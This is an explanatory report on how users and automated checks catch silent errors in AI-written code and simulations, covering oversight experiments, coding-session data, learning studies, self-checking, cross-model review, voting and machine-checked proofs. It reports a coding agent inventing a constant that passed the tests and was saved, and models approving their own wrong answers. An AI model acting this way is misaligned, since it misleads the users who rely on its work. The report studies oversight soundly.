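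Specialists also miss errors. The experts who wrote the reference files for the 220 simulation requests got the sign of a reaction wrong in 34 of them. Subject knowledge lets people notice an error only if they check the part that contains it.

### What helps people notice

In Latif's survey, developers who read AI-written code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. This is a correlation in self-reported data, and careful developers may differ in other ways, so experiments give better evidence about what works.

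A financial incentive helped a little. In some of the film experiments, participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They asked the AI for advice slightly less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. People with the same incentive but no AI got 33% right.

Links to sources did better, at least in the experiment with factual questions. They lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI gave sources for a wrong answer, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the benefit. For a program, the equivalent of a source might be the published equation or measured value that a line of code relies on.

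Another approach is to make people think about the problem before they see the AI's answer. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment with other AI aids in which this reduced over-reliance but took more effort. The graphene study's advice to estimate the growth time before looking at the simulation is similar. Thinking first gives users an expectation of their own, which the marketing professionals lacked, but only if they know enough about the problem to form one.

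Coding tools can also highlight the parts of a program most likely to be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues report that these highlights can direct programmers' attention to errors, depending on how the tool chooses what to mark. In one study, the tool marked the code to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, and programmers behaved no differently. This fits with silent failures, since a model can assign a high probability to a standard formula even when it is in the wrong place.

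Some teachers have started to plant bugs in AI-written code. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland, with data from 917 students. Students described a task in words and a model wrote the code. If the code passed the hidden tests, the system had the model add a small, realistic bug and checked that the altered code still ran but failed a test. Students could rarely finish a task by prompting alone, so they usually had to read the code and repair it.

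The students edited the code directly more often for planted bugs than for the model's ordinary failures, and their next attempt succeeded more often. When the code had failed because of their own prompt, they more often rewrote the prompt. Many students said afterwards that they had become more careful about checking. But the system showed them which tests had failed, so they practised finding and fixing a bug they already knew existed. The comparison doesn't show whether they would later notice more errors without such a warning.

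*BugSpotter* (2024) describes an exercise closer to the problem of silent failures. Students get a description of what a program should do and a version with a bug, and have to find an input for which the output is wrong. For the program that averaged a shop's two customer groups, a student would have to choose groups of different sizes and calculate the correct average by hand. A language model generates the faulty programs, and in a large class, students did about as well on these exercises as on ones an instructor had written. Providing this practice therefore takes little work, but whether it helps students spot errors in real work is still unknown.

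## 400,000 coding sessions: how much the user's knowledge matters

Unlike the marketing professionals and engineering students, who judged work on tasks that researchers had chosen, people who use a coding agent choose their own tasks and can steer the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that people who knew the subject of their task succeeded about twice as often as novices, while working in software made little difference. This partly counters the view that only programmers can use these tools safely. However, Anthropic inferred success from signs such as passed tests, saved code and the user's approval, so a silent failure could easily count as a success.

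### How Claude rated users and results

Anthropic had Claude read each session's transcript and rate the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert, without testing what the user knew. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it.

Expertise here means knowledge of the task at hand, so a senior engineer who asks a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a script must follow to reconcile the books, and then spot the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

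Claude also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. The strictest measure, verified success, also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a passed test suite, a matching commit (a change saved in the project's history) or the user's explicit approval. For fairness, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation.

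| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Many of the sessions without verified success were partly successful or ended without hard evidence, so the low figures for verified success don't mean that most sessions failed. "Trouble" means visible problems, such as an error message, a failed test or a frustrated user.

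Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%.

Anthropic concludes that knowing a subject well matters more than being able to write code. The data point that way, but the comparisons don't fully separate the two. For many tasks, as in the Rust example, the subject is programming. People outside software occupations may also program well, and scientists were one of the larger groups among them.

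### How unnoticed errors distort the success rate

When the cosmology agent added the invented number 0.27, every test passed and the agent saved the change. If the session had ended there, it would probably have counted as a verified success, but the physicist's question about the number would have changed that record to show a problem.

A small example shows how this can affect a comparison. Suppose novices and experts each run 100 sessions, and for each group the agent's first result is right in 60 and wrong in 40. Novices notice 10 of the 40 errors and get 2 of them fixed. Experts notice 30. A session counts as a failure only if the user notices an error and cannot get it fixed. The table shows the results if experts get 10 of their 30 errors fixed, and if they get all 30 fixed.

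| | Novices | Experts, 10 fixed | Experts, 30 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Error noticed and fixed | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Error noticed, not fixed | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Error not noticed | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| **Recorded successes** | **92** | **80** | **100** |
| **Correct results** | **62** | **70** | **90** |

In the first case, the novices appear to be 12 points better, although the experts have 8 more correct results. In the second, the experts lead in both recorded successes and correct results, but the recorded gap is 8 points and the real gap is 28. Noticing an error never raises the recorded success rate here, because an overlooked error already counts as a success. If the agent can't fix the error, noticing it lowers the rate.

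Experts do better in Anthropic's data. If novices overlook more errors, as seems likely, their real disadvantage is larger than reported. The small difference between intermediate users and experts is even less certain, because experts may differ mainly in noticing subtle mistakes. The figures on trouble don't resolve this uncertainty, since they don't include silent failures.

The method could also exaggerate the gap. Asking Claude to run tests may raise a user's expertise rating whether or not they know more, and if the tests pass, they also provide hard evidence that the session succeeded. This can't easily explain the whole gap, because novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence.

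Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software workers. Anthropic suggests that management skills may help managers direct an agent, but also that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for, which would distort the comparison between occupations.

### What approval and saved code are worth

Approval would be good evidence if users checked results carefully first. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. When Claude produced something such as code or a document, users gave more detailed directions than in other conversations, but they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1). These differences are small, and some users may have tested the code where the researchers couldn't see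 it.

Saved code can contain errors too. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. They scanned each commit with a program that searches for known security weaknesses. Commits in which the agent had written nearly all the code introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written everything. (A single rule, about how projects refer to outside build tools, accounted for a third of the weaknesses found, so the gap may say little about other kinds of error.)

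Developers also kept more of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code (65%) than when they shared the writing (56%). Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean the code was better or that the developers checked it less. A commit counts as hard evidence of success in either case. Even passing tests is limited evidence, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

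Success is also hard to judge from a transcript. Two of the *SWE-chat* researchers independently rated 90 sessions from 0 to 100, and their agreement was only 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They ranked the sessions similarly but often disagreed about how successful each one was. The best model reached 0.60 against ratings the two had agreed on together. Even with perfect agreement, all the raters could have missed an error that the transcript didn't reveal.

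Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits if people who don't work in software believe they can use it. However, it acknowledges in its report that it has no data on real-world outcomes and that the ratings are hard to validate, partly because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

If knowledge matters this much, so does whether people gain or lose it by working with AI. An earlier randomised trial by Anthropic researchers was less favourable to the company's products. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as run a timer while other functions are working.

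Half the developers could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write complete, correct solutions. The other half had no AI. Everyone had 35 minutes and then took a quiz on Trio without AI. In the first pilot, 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings in the second pilot reduced this only to 25%. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

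The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 of 27 points, which would be 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size, d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), was 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that about 77% of the people who worked without AI scored higher than the average AI user.

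The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the chatbot. But everyone in the AI group finished, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

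How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a lot. Those who let it write all the code averaged 39%, and those who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their errors averaged 24%. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and the two who had it write the code and then asked questions to understand it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more whichever approach they used.

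### Later trials and conflicting evidence

Coding agents leave users even less to do than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

Students who used the agent built better games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.80). When they then had to add features without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot users, but only because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

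The students also took a quiz on web programming beforehand. Among chatbot users, those with higher quiz scores built better games. Among agent users, quiz scores made no clear difference to the game but still predicted how well the students understood the code. This could help explain the small gap between occupations in Anthropic's data, because the agent can produce equally good results for two people even if one understands much less of the result than the other.

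Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 students three short tasks in C and let them use either ChatGPT or Google without its AI features. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the tasks and the Google users 69%. But on questions that tested their memory of the work, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the Google users 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The effect sizes were 0.71 and 0.77.

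Some of this difference may be due to time spent on the tasks rather than AI use. The ChatGPT users had less time to learn, since they spent 16 minutes on average and the others spent 24. Some questions also covered details of the submitted code, which people remember better if they wrote the code themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, though, the groups took about equally long and the AI users still learned less.

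Evidence from courses is less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies from 2023 to 2025 with 1,069 learners. Overall, access to AI while learning to program had a small, non-significant effect on exam results (g = 0.14, a measure very similar to d). The effect was 0.76 when students could use AI in the exam and practically zero (−0.06) when they couldn't. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) similarly reports better task performance but no significant difference in conceptual understanding. Students in a course also have lectures and other exercises, which may make up for what they don't learn while using AI.

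These studies are all about learning to program, but the newcomer with the graphene reactor lacked knowledge of heat transfer and fluid flow. AI can help people learn a subject. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later (effect sizes of 0.28 and 0.21).

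The students with AI spent a little less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, and they did better on the tests than students without access to AI. The gains faded for the few who mainly had it write the essay. This fits the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's trial, although in both studies the participants chose how to use the AI.

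People who already know a lot may also find it easier to learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and later worked without it. The senior lawyers' unaided work had improved, but the junior lawyers' had not.

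## Automated checking: what can replace a human reviewer

Agents produce more work than experts can read, and reviewers who don't know the subject miss many of the errors. Software can do much of the checking. The methods range from asking the model that wrote a program to review it, to having a small, well-understood program check a formal proof step by step. But every method compares the program with some statement of what it should do, so a plausible mistake in that statement usually gets through.

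### Asking the model to check its own work

Song and colleagues tested self-checking on their 220 simulation requests. The seven models that had listed the requested physics before writing their files got one chance per run to correct each file. Depending on the run, they received an instruction to review the file against the request and the list, the log from running the file in MOOSE, or a report from the researchers' checker. The report compared the file with the model's list, item by item. For example, when GPT-5.4 had listed a diffusion coefficient of 30 but used 1 in the file, the report identified the coefficient and gave both values.

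The table shows how each kind of help changed the average score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures agreement with the expert's reference.

| Model | Score before | Self-check | MOOSE log | Checker's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | +0.004 | +0.008 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | +0.005 | +0.017 | −0.013 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | +0.004 | +0.016 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.798 | +0.018 | +0.007 | +0.042 |
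| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.793 | +0.021 | −0.019 | +0.004 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.193 | +0.060 | +0.038 | +0.070 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.236 | +0.052 | +0.062 | +0.076 |

Self-checking helped the five OpenAI models very little. The two small Qwen models improved more with every kind of help, mostly because the checker could not read many of their first files but could read the second ones.

Reports that listed precise mismatches made three models worse, because a model's list of requested values can be wrong where its file is right. For example, if the request and the file both give a coefficient of 30 but the list has 3, the report gives 3 as the expected value, and the model changes the file to match. Of the 35 files that GPT-5.4 mini made worse after reading a report, 28 followed this pattern, as did 30 of the 54 that GPT-5.4 made worse. Self-checks caused this error only twice across both models. The report's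 wording probably contributed, since it called such items definite mismatches even though the file differed only from the list, not from the request.

An execution check would have preferred the damaged files. After the report, 143 of GPT-5.4's files ran, compared with 138 after the self-check.

Song and colleagues then corrected the lists in stages, using the expert references, and repeated the test with three models. This table shows how much better or worse the report did than the self-check.

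| Share of list errors corrected | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.037 | −0.018 | −0.048 |
| One third | 0.000 | +0.025 | −0.021 |
| Two thirds | +0.026 | +0.041 | −0.001 |
| All | +0.038 | +0.047 | +0.012 |

The checker was the same throughout, so the lists must have caused the damage. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate lists of the seven models, yet only 58 of its 220 needed no correction. Even a correct list didn't guarantee a correct file. The best score with the expert's own specification was 0.911, by GPT-6 Sol. Extended reasoning, which the researchers had switched off, or more rounds of repair might have raised that score.

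This kind of checker also needs a simulation language in which the equations are written out. Song and colleagues name FEniCS, FreeFEM, FiPy and Devito as other candidates. OpenFOAM, a program for simulating fluid flow, would need a different approach.

### Looking at the animation

A model can also judge what a program produces instead of reading the code. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) describes a system that writes a physics animation, takes eight frames at equal intervals and gives them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a list of criteria, such as whether a wave moves smoothly from left to right. If the animation scores too low, the system tries again, up to ten times. Each animation costs about 20 cents.

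Some errors are much easier to see in a picture than in code. When a model wrote a simulation of electromagnetic waves in a single attempt, the result broke up into a checkerboard pattern, a classic sign of an unstable calculation. A simulated fluid flow lacked the eddies it should have had. The versions made with a visual check had neither fault.

The overall figures are weaker evidence. Animations averaged 91% for accuracy, and six of seven scenarios reached the 85% target, but the vision model that gave these ratings had also written the code. The paper mainly compares its results with a success rate of about 40%, which comes from 2023 tests of GPT-4 on other problems.

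The seventh scenario was a false alarm. It showed a chemical reaction that loses energy as it forms patterns, and the system marked it down because one of its criteria required constant energy. That criterion suits a frictionless spring but not this reaction, so choosing the criteria required the same domain expertise as building the simulation. In another scenario, heat and salt mixed so slowly that the model at first classified the animation as a still picture. Small numerical errors would probably go unnoticed too, as with SimuScene's videos.

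### A judge that applies mathematical tests

Numerical analysts have stricter tests, and *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that applies them automatically. One agent turns the request into a specification. A second, the Judge, checks the specification and the planned method. A third writes and runs the program, and the Judge then checks the result. The Judge relies mainly on three tests.

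The problem must be well-posed, which means that it has exactly one solution and that a small change in the inputs changes the solution only slightly. The sealed tube problem fails this test if it asks for the final state without giving the starting amount of dye. Any uniform concentration then satisfies the equation, so whichever one a solver returns is arbitrary.

The method must also converge at a known rate. Halving the step in Euler's method should roughly halve the error. In the spring simulation, reducing the step from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the excess energy at time 1 from 1.0% to 0.5%. The Judge rejected a common method that is unsuitable for a combustion problem in which some processes run about ten billion times faster than others.

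Finally, the system calculates an upper limit for the error, which is often possible without knowing the exact answer. Suppose a program solves x² = 2 and returns 1.414. The square of 1.414 is 1.999396, which is 0.000604 too small. From there upwards, x² grows at least 2.828 times as fast as x, so the true root can be larger by at most

0.000604 / 2.828 < 0.00022

If the user had wanted the solution of x² = 3, this calculation would be just as valid, but the answer would be wrong.

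After a run, the Judge also checks for physically impossible results. In one CT scan test without the Judge, the system assumed the scanner had turned 360° instead of 180°. The reconstructed image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values, which are physically impossible.

Yang reports results for 134 cases. Without the Judge, 56 (42%) were silently wrong. The checks before the run reduced this to 8, and the checks afterwards reduced it to 2 (1.5%). But the 134 include 12 problems Yang used to design the Judge and 50 chosen to probe its limits, so the other 72 are better evidence. These came from twelve outside scientists, who each submitted six problems they had already solved. An independent coordinator collected them all before the system ran any. With the Judge, the system solved 64 of the 72 (89%), compared with 53% without it. Of the other eight, it rejected three as ill-posed and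 two as ambiguously worded, two ran out of memory, and one produced a wrong answer. Most of the failures were therefore visible to the user.

The two silent failures among the 134 occurred where a problem branches, meaning that its equations start to have more than one solution. For example, an upright ruler pressed at both ends stays straight up to a certain load and then bows to one side. A straight ruler still satisfies the equations beyond that load, so a program can solve them accurately and describe something that would not happen. Yang proposes ways to detect such cases but has not tested them.

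A wrong specification is the more ordinary danger. When Yang tried 20 deliberately difficult requests, the first agent wrote wrong equations for four of them. The Judge flagged all four because the units didn't match or a value was physically impossible. Neither check would catch a diffusivity of 1 instead of 0.1, which has the right units and is physically possible. Wrong coefficients were the most common mistake in the MOOSE files from May. Yang acknowledges that the error limit holds only if the specification is correct, and that a language model writes it.

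Yang is the paper's only author and works for the company that develops the system. The outside scientists reduce this conflict of interest, but so far other researchers have repeated only the work on the 12 problems used in the design.

### A second model from another developer

A model from another developer should be a more independent reviewer than one from the same developer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge and judge one another's answers. They measured how much more often an approved answer was right than an average one. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a reviewer approves 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 approved answers are right, or 82%, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the reviewer approves 24 of the wrong answers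 instead, 69% of the approved answers are right, and the gain falls to 9 points.

Models gained least when they checked their own answers, somewhat more when a related model checked them, and most when a model from another family did. The better a model was at solving problems, the more readily it approved wrong answers from itself or related models. Lu and colleagues suspect that a separate self-check adds little because newer models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers.

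Models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 open models true and false claims and looked at which false claims two models both accepted. If each model wrongly accepts a share p of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

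p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of them. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations for models of the same family and of different families, respectively, when they used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The measured share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%, so using different families no longer helped. When the verdicts came from the models' written answers, both models accepted more false claims, 13.3% on average.

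The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the first, a reviewer from another model family avoids the leniency that models show towards their own answers. That leniency wasn't a factor in the second study, because neither model had written the claims.

Some contradictions reveal an error that two models share, even when nobody knows the right answer. If both models label "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, both have made a mistake. A consistency check misses the error when both models label only the false claim as true, because their answers then contain no contradiction.

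Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate models. The models in these studies are mostly small or old, but Schwartz also found that GPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes all missed the same terms.

### Several programs and a vote

Several agents can each write their own version of a program and a vote can decide which result to use, instead of one program being reviewed. Engineers have long used this method, called N-version programming, where failures are especially dangerous. It works best if the versions fail independently, but a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 programmers found that their versions did not.

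Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated an earlier experiment with coding agents from several developers. The agents wrote programs that decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of 69 versions, 48 passed 200 initial tests and were then run on a million more. 27 of those 48 made no errors in the million tests. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

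Most of the faulty versions shared a mistake in geometry. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and agents from different developers calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that covers them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) lie almost on a line. A circle of radius 1 covers them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. If the permitted radius is 2, the faulty program rejects these points even though they fit.

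Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. One very bad version, with 10,469 failures per million, inflated the first average; the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting was good at removing that version's unusual mistakes, but three programs that compute the same wrong circle will still agree on the wrong answer.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and also found that different versions of a program tended to fail together. A vote among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five versions came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking the models for unconventional solutions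 made almost no difference. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values.

Disagreement between versions of a program is still useful because it shows a person where to look. Agreement is harder to interpret, since the versions may all be right or all contain the same mistake.

### Machine-checked proof

Proof checking avoids the problem of shared errors because it doesn't rely on a model's opinion. Lean is a programming language in which people or language models can write theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small central program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, regardless of who or what wrote it or how convincing it sounds.

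On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note but no paper. *黎曼猜想证明获认证* (Liu, 2026) says it might fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. No referee could read that much, but certifying the proof took only a day.

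*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how software checked a proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof. All of them worked on a plain export, so nothing hidden in the source code could interfere with them.

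The certification also had to establish that Alpöge had proved the right theorem, since a flawless proof can be of a different statement. Specialists in Lean and number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that the proved theorem was exactly that statement. According to the hypothesis, all zeros of the function, apart from some well-known ones, lie on a certain line. If a mistake in the definition left the function with no other zeros, the statement would be true because there was nothing to check, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. A person has to rule this out, but only has to read a brief statement and the definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines.

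Proofs can cover ordinary software too. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, and proved it correct. According to the theorem, compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This covers every possible input of that size, which no test suite could do. But the theorem doesn't say that the compressed data is smaller. A program that left everything unchanged in both directions would satisfy it as well. (The new version also passed zlib's tests, which such a program would presumably fail.)

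Parts of a simulation can also have proofs. The algebra showing that x² + v² + hxv stays constant for the corrected spring is a short proof that Lean could check. The proof holds for exact numbers, but a computer rounds, and it doesn't show whether the real spring has friction.

### Reading the specification instead of the code

Good checkers let people spend their time on the specification, which is usually much shorter than the code. Even the largest of the 220 simulation requests, the chain of reactions in a tube, can be specified by a short list of terms, boundary conditions and coefficients. Someone who knows the chemistry could compare that list with the request in a few minutes, without knowing MOOSE. In Song and colleagues' test, correcting a third of the errors in GPT-5.4's lists was enough to stop the reports from doing worse than a self-check.

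A specification can look complete and still allow two readings. The missile program's specification didn't make clear which of two angles to compare with a limit. In exact arithmetic both choices give the same answer, but the task required a comparison that ignores tiny differences, so they could give different answers when an angle was very close to the limit. Some versions written with Gemini failed because they used one angle and the researchers' reference program used the other.

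Omissions are even harder to catch. Castro and colleagues removed a diffusion correction from one copy of their guide, and a reviewer who compared the agent's model with that copy line by line would have found no difference. To notice the missing correction, the reviewer would have had to know that porous material slows diffusion and check whether the model accounted for it.

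## What science and engineering require before a computed result is trusted

Simulations had missing corrections and wrong boundary conditions long before language models existed. Engineers have relied on simulations for decades and have standard checks for deciding whether to trust one. These checks don't depend on who wrote the program, so they also apply to AI-written code. The checks differ a lot in which errors they can find.

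### Five checks on a loaded bar

For example, a program might calculate how far the free end of a steel bar sinks under a load. The bar is one metre long and 5 cm square, with one end fixed in a wall and a load of 1,000 newtons (the weight of about 100 kg) on the other. The program divides the bar into short pieces and solves the standard bending equation.

An engineer would first repeat the calculation with a finer grid. Suppose the error is 0.004 mm at one spacing and 0.001 mm at half that spacing. If the error is proportional to the spacing to the power p, halving the spacing divides the error by 2ᵖ. In this case

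0.004 / 0.001 = 4 = 2²

so p, the order of the method, is 2. Euler's method has order 1. Textbooks give the order of every common method, so a program that should have order 2 and shows order 1 probably contains a mistake.

Usually nobody knows the exact answer, so the engineer has to estimate the error by comparing results from three grids. If the results are 3.196, 3.199 and 3.19975 mm, the changes between them are 0.003 and 0.00075 mm. The second change is a quarter of the first, so for a second-order method the remaining error is about a third of the second change, or 0.00025 mm.

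All of this still works if the bar is aluminium but somebody entered the stiffness of steel. The results settle on 3.2 mm, while the real bar sinks 9.1 mm.

Another check is to run the program on a problem with a known answer. For this bar, a handbook formula gives 3.2 mm. Where no formula exists, engineers can choose an answer and work out which problem it solves. Take the diffusion equation on a line from 0 to 1, with the concentration c held at zero at both ends:

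∂c/∂t = D ∂²c/∂x² + s

If we choose c = e^(−t) sin(πx), the left side is −c and the second derivative is −π²c, so the source s must be (Dπ² − 1) e^(−t) sin(πx). The engineer enters that source with D = 0.1 and starts the program from sin(πx). At time 1, the concentration in the middle should be 0.37. A program that ignores the setting for D and uses 1, as in the MOOSE example, gives a value near zero. But if the user had wrongly entered 1, the engineer would probably have built the test with 1 as well, and the program would pass.

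Balances and limiting cases can catch some wrong equations too. The wall must push up on the bar with 1,000 newtons. Doubling the load must make the end sink twice as far, and doubling the bar's length must make it sink eight times as far. The graphene study's run without a reaction was a check of this kind. These checks still depend on what the person expects. If somebody types 100 newtons instead of 1,000, the wall will push back with 100 and the forces will still balance.

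The remaining checks are to measure a real bar and to state how uncertain the calculated and measured values are. Suppose the calculation gives 3.2 mm, with an uncertainty of 0.15 mm because nobody knows the stiffness and thickness exactly, and the measurement gives 3.8 mm, with an uncertainty of 0.1 mm. The two ranges don't overlap, so something is missing from the model. A wall that lets the bar tilt by 0.03 degrees would be enough to explain the difference. If either uncertainty were a whole millimetre, the ranges would overlap, and we couldn't tell from the same measurement that anything was missing.

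| Check | Mistake in solving the equations | Wrong equation, number or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Finer grid | Usually finds it | Misses it |
| Known answer | Finds it if the test uses the faulty part | Misses it if the test repeats the mistake |
| Balance | Often finds it | Sometimes finds it |
| Limiting case | Often finds it | Often finds it, if the person knows the limit |
| Measurement, with uncertainties | Finds it if it is large enough | Finds it if it is large enough and no fitted constant hides it |

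### Rules from NASA, ASME and the FDA

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of the agency's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Two of its 43 requirements are that a model be verified and that it be validated. Projects must also record the model's assumptions, its units, its known defects, the conditions under which it has been verified, and what counts as an acceptable result. For the cosmology program with the invented number 0.27, this record would have shown that the program had been verified for only one universe at one moment.

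NASA divides verification into two parts. Code verification means checking whether the program contains everything in its design and nothing more. Solution verification means checking whether a particular run is accurate enough, so it has to be done every time somebody uses the program. Solution verification also covers typing errors, and one common way to catch them is to log all the inputs and compare them with the intended ones. That comparison would have exposed the diffusion coefficient of 1 that GPT-5.4 wrote instead of 30.

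Validation also has two parts. Someone must first confirm that the equations suit the problem, then compare the model's results with measurements. On NASA's scale from 0 ("insufficient evidence") to 4, a model can't score above 1 for validation without the first step, however well it fits the data. The order matters because a fitted constant can hide a missing correction, as with the CO₂ device. The graphene model would score at most 1 because nobody had compared it with measured growth rates.

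Two of the recommendations seem especially relevant to coding agents. A simulation that fails should report how and where it failed, so that nobody uses a misleading result. And the people who run simulations should learn to recognise unrealistic output.

How strictly a project should follow the standard depends on what happens if the decision is wrong and how much it rests on the simulation. NASA suggests this scheme, which projects may adapt:

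| Evidence for the decision | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the simulation | no need | discretion | full | full | full |
| Mainly the simulation | no need | discretion | discretion | full | full |
| Simulation and other evidence equally | no need | discretion | discretion | discretion | full |
| Mainly other evidence | no need | no need | no need | discretion | discretion |
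| Almost entirely other evidence | no need | no need | no need | no need | discretion |

"Full" means that the project should meet every requirement, and "discretion" leaves the choice to its managers. Catastrophic harm includes death and permanent disability. If a part could kill someone and only a simulation supports its design, the full standard applies. Ample physical tests of the part move it to the bottom row. Such tests can therefore replace some of the checking of the program, which is useful when an agent wrote the program and nobody has read all of it.

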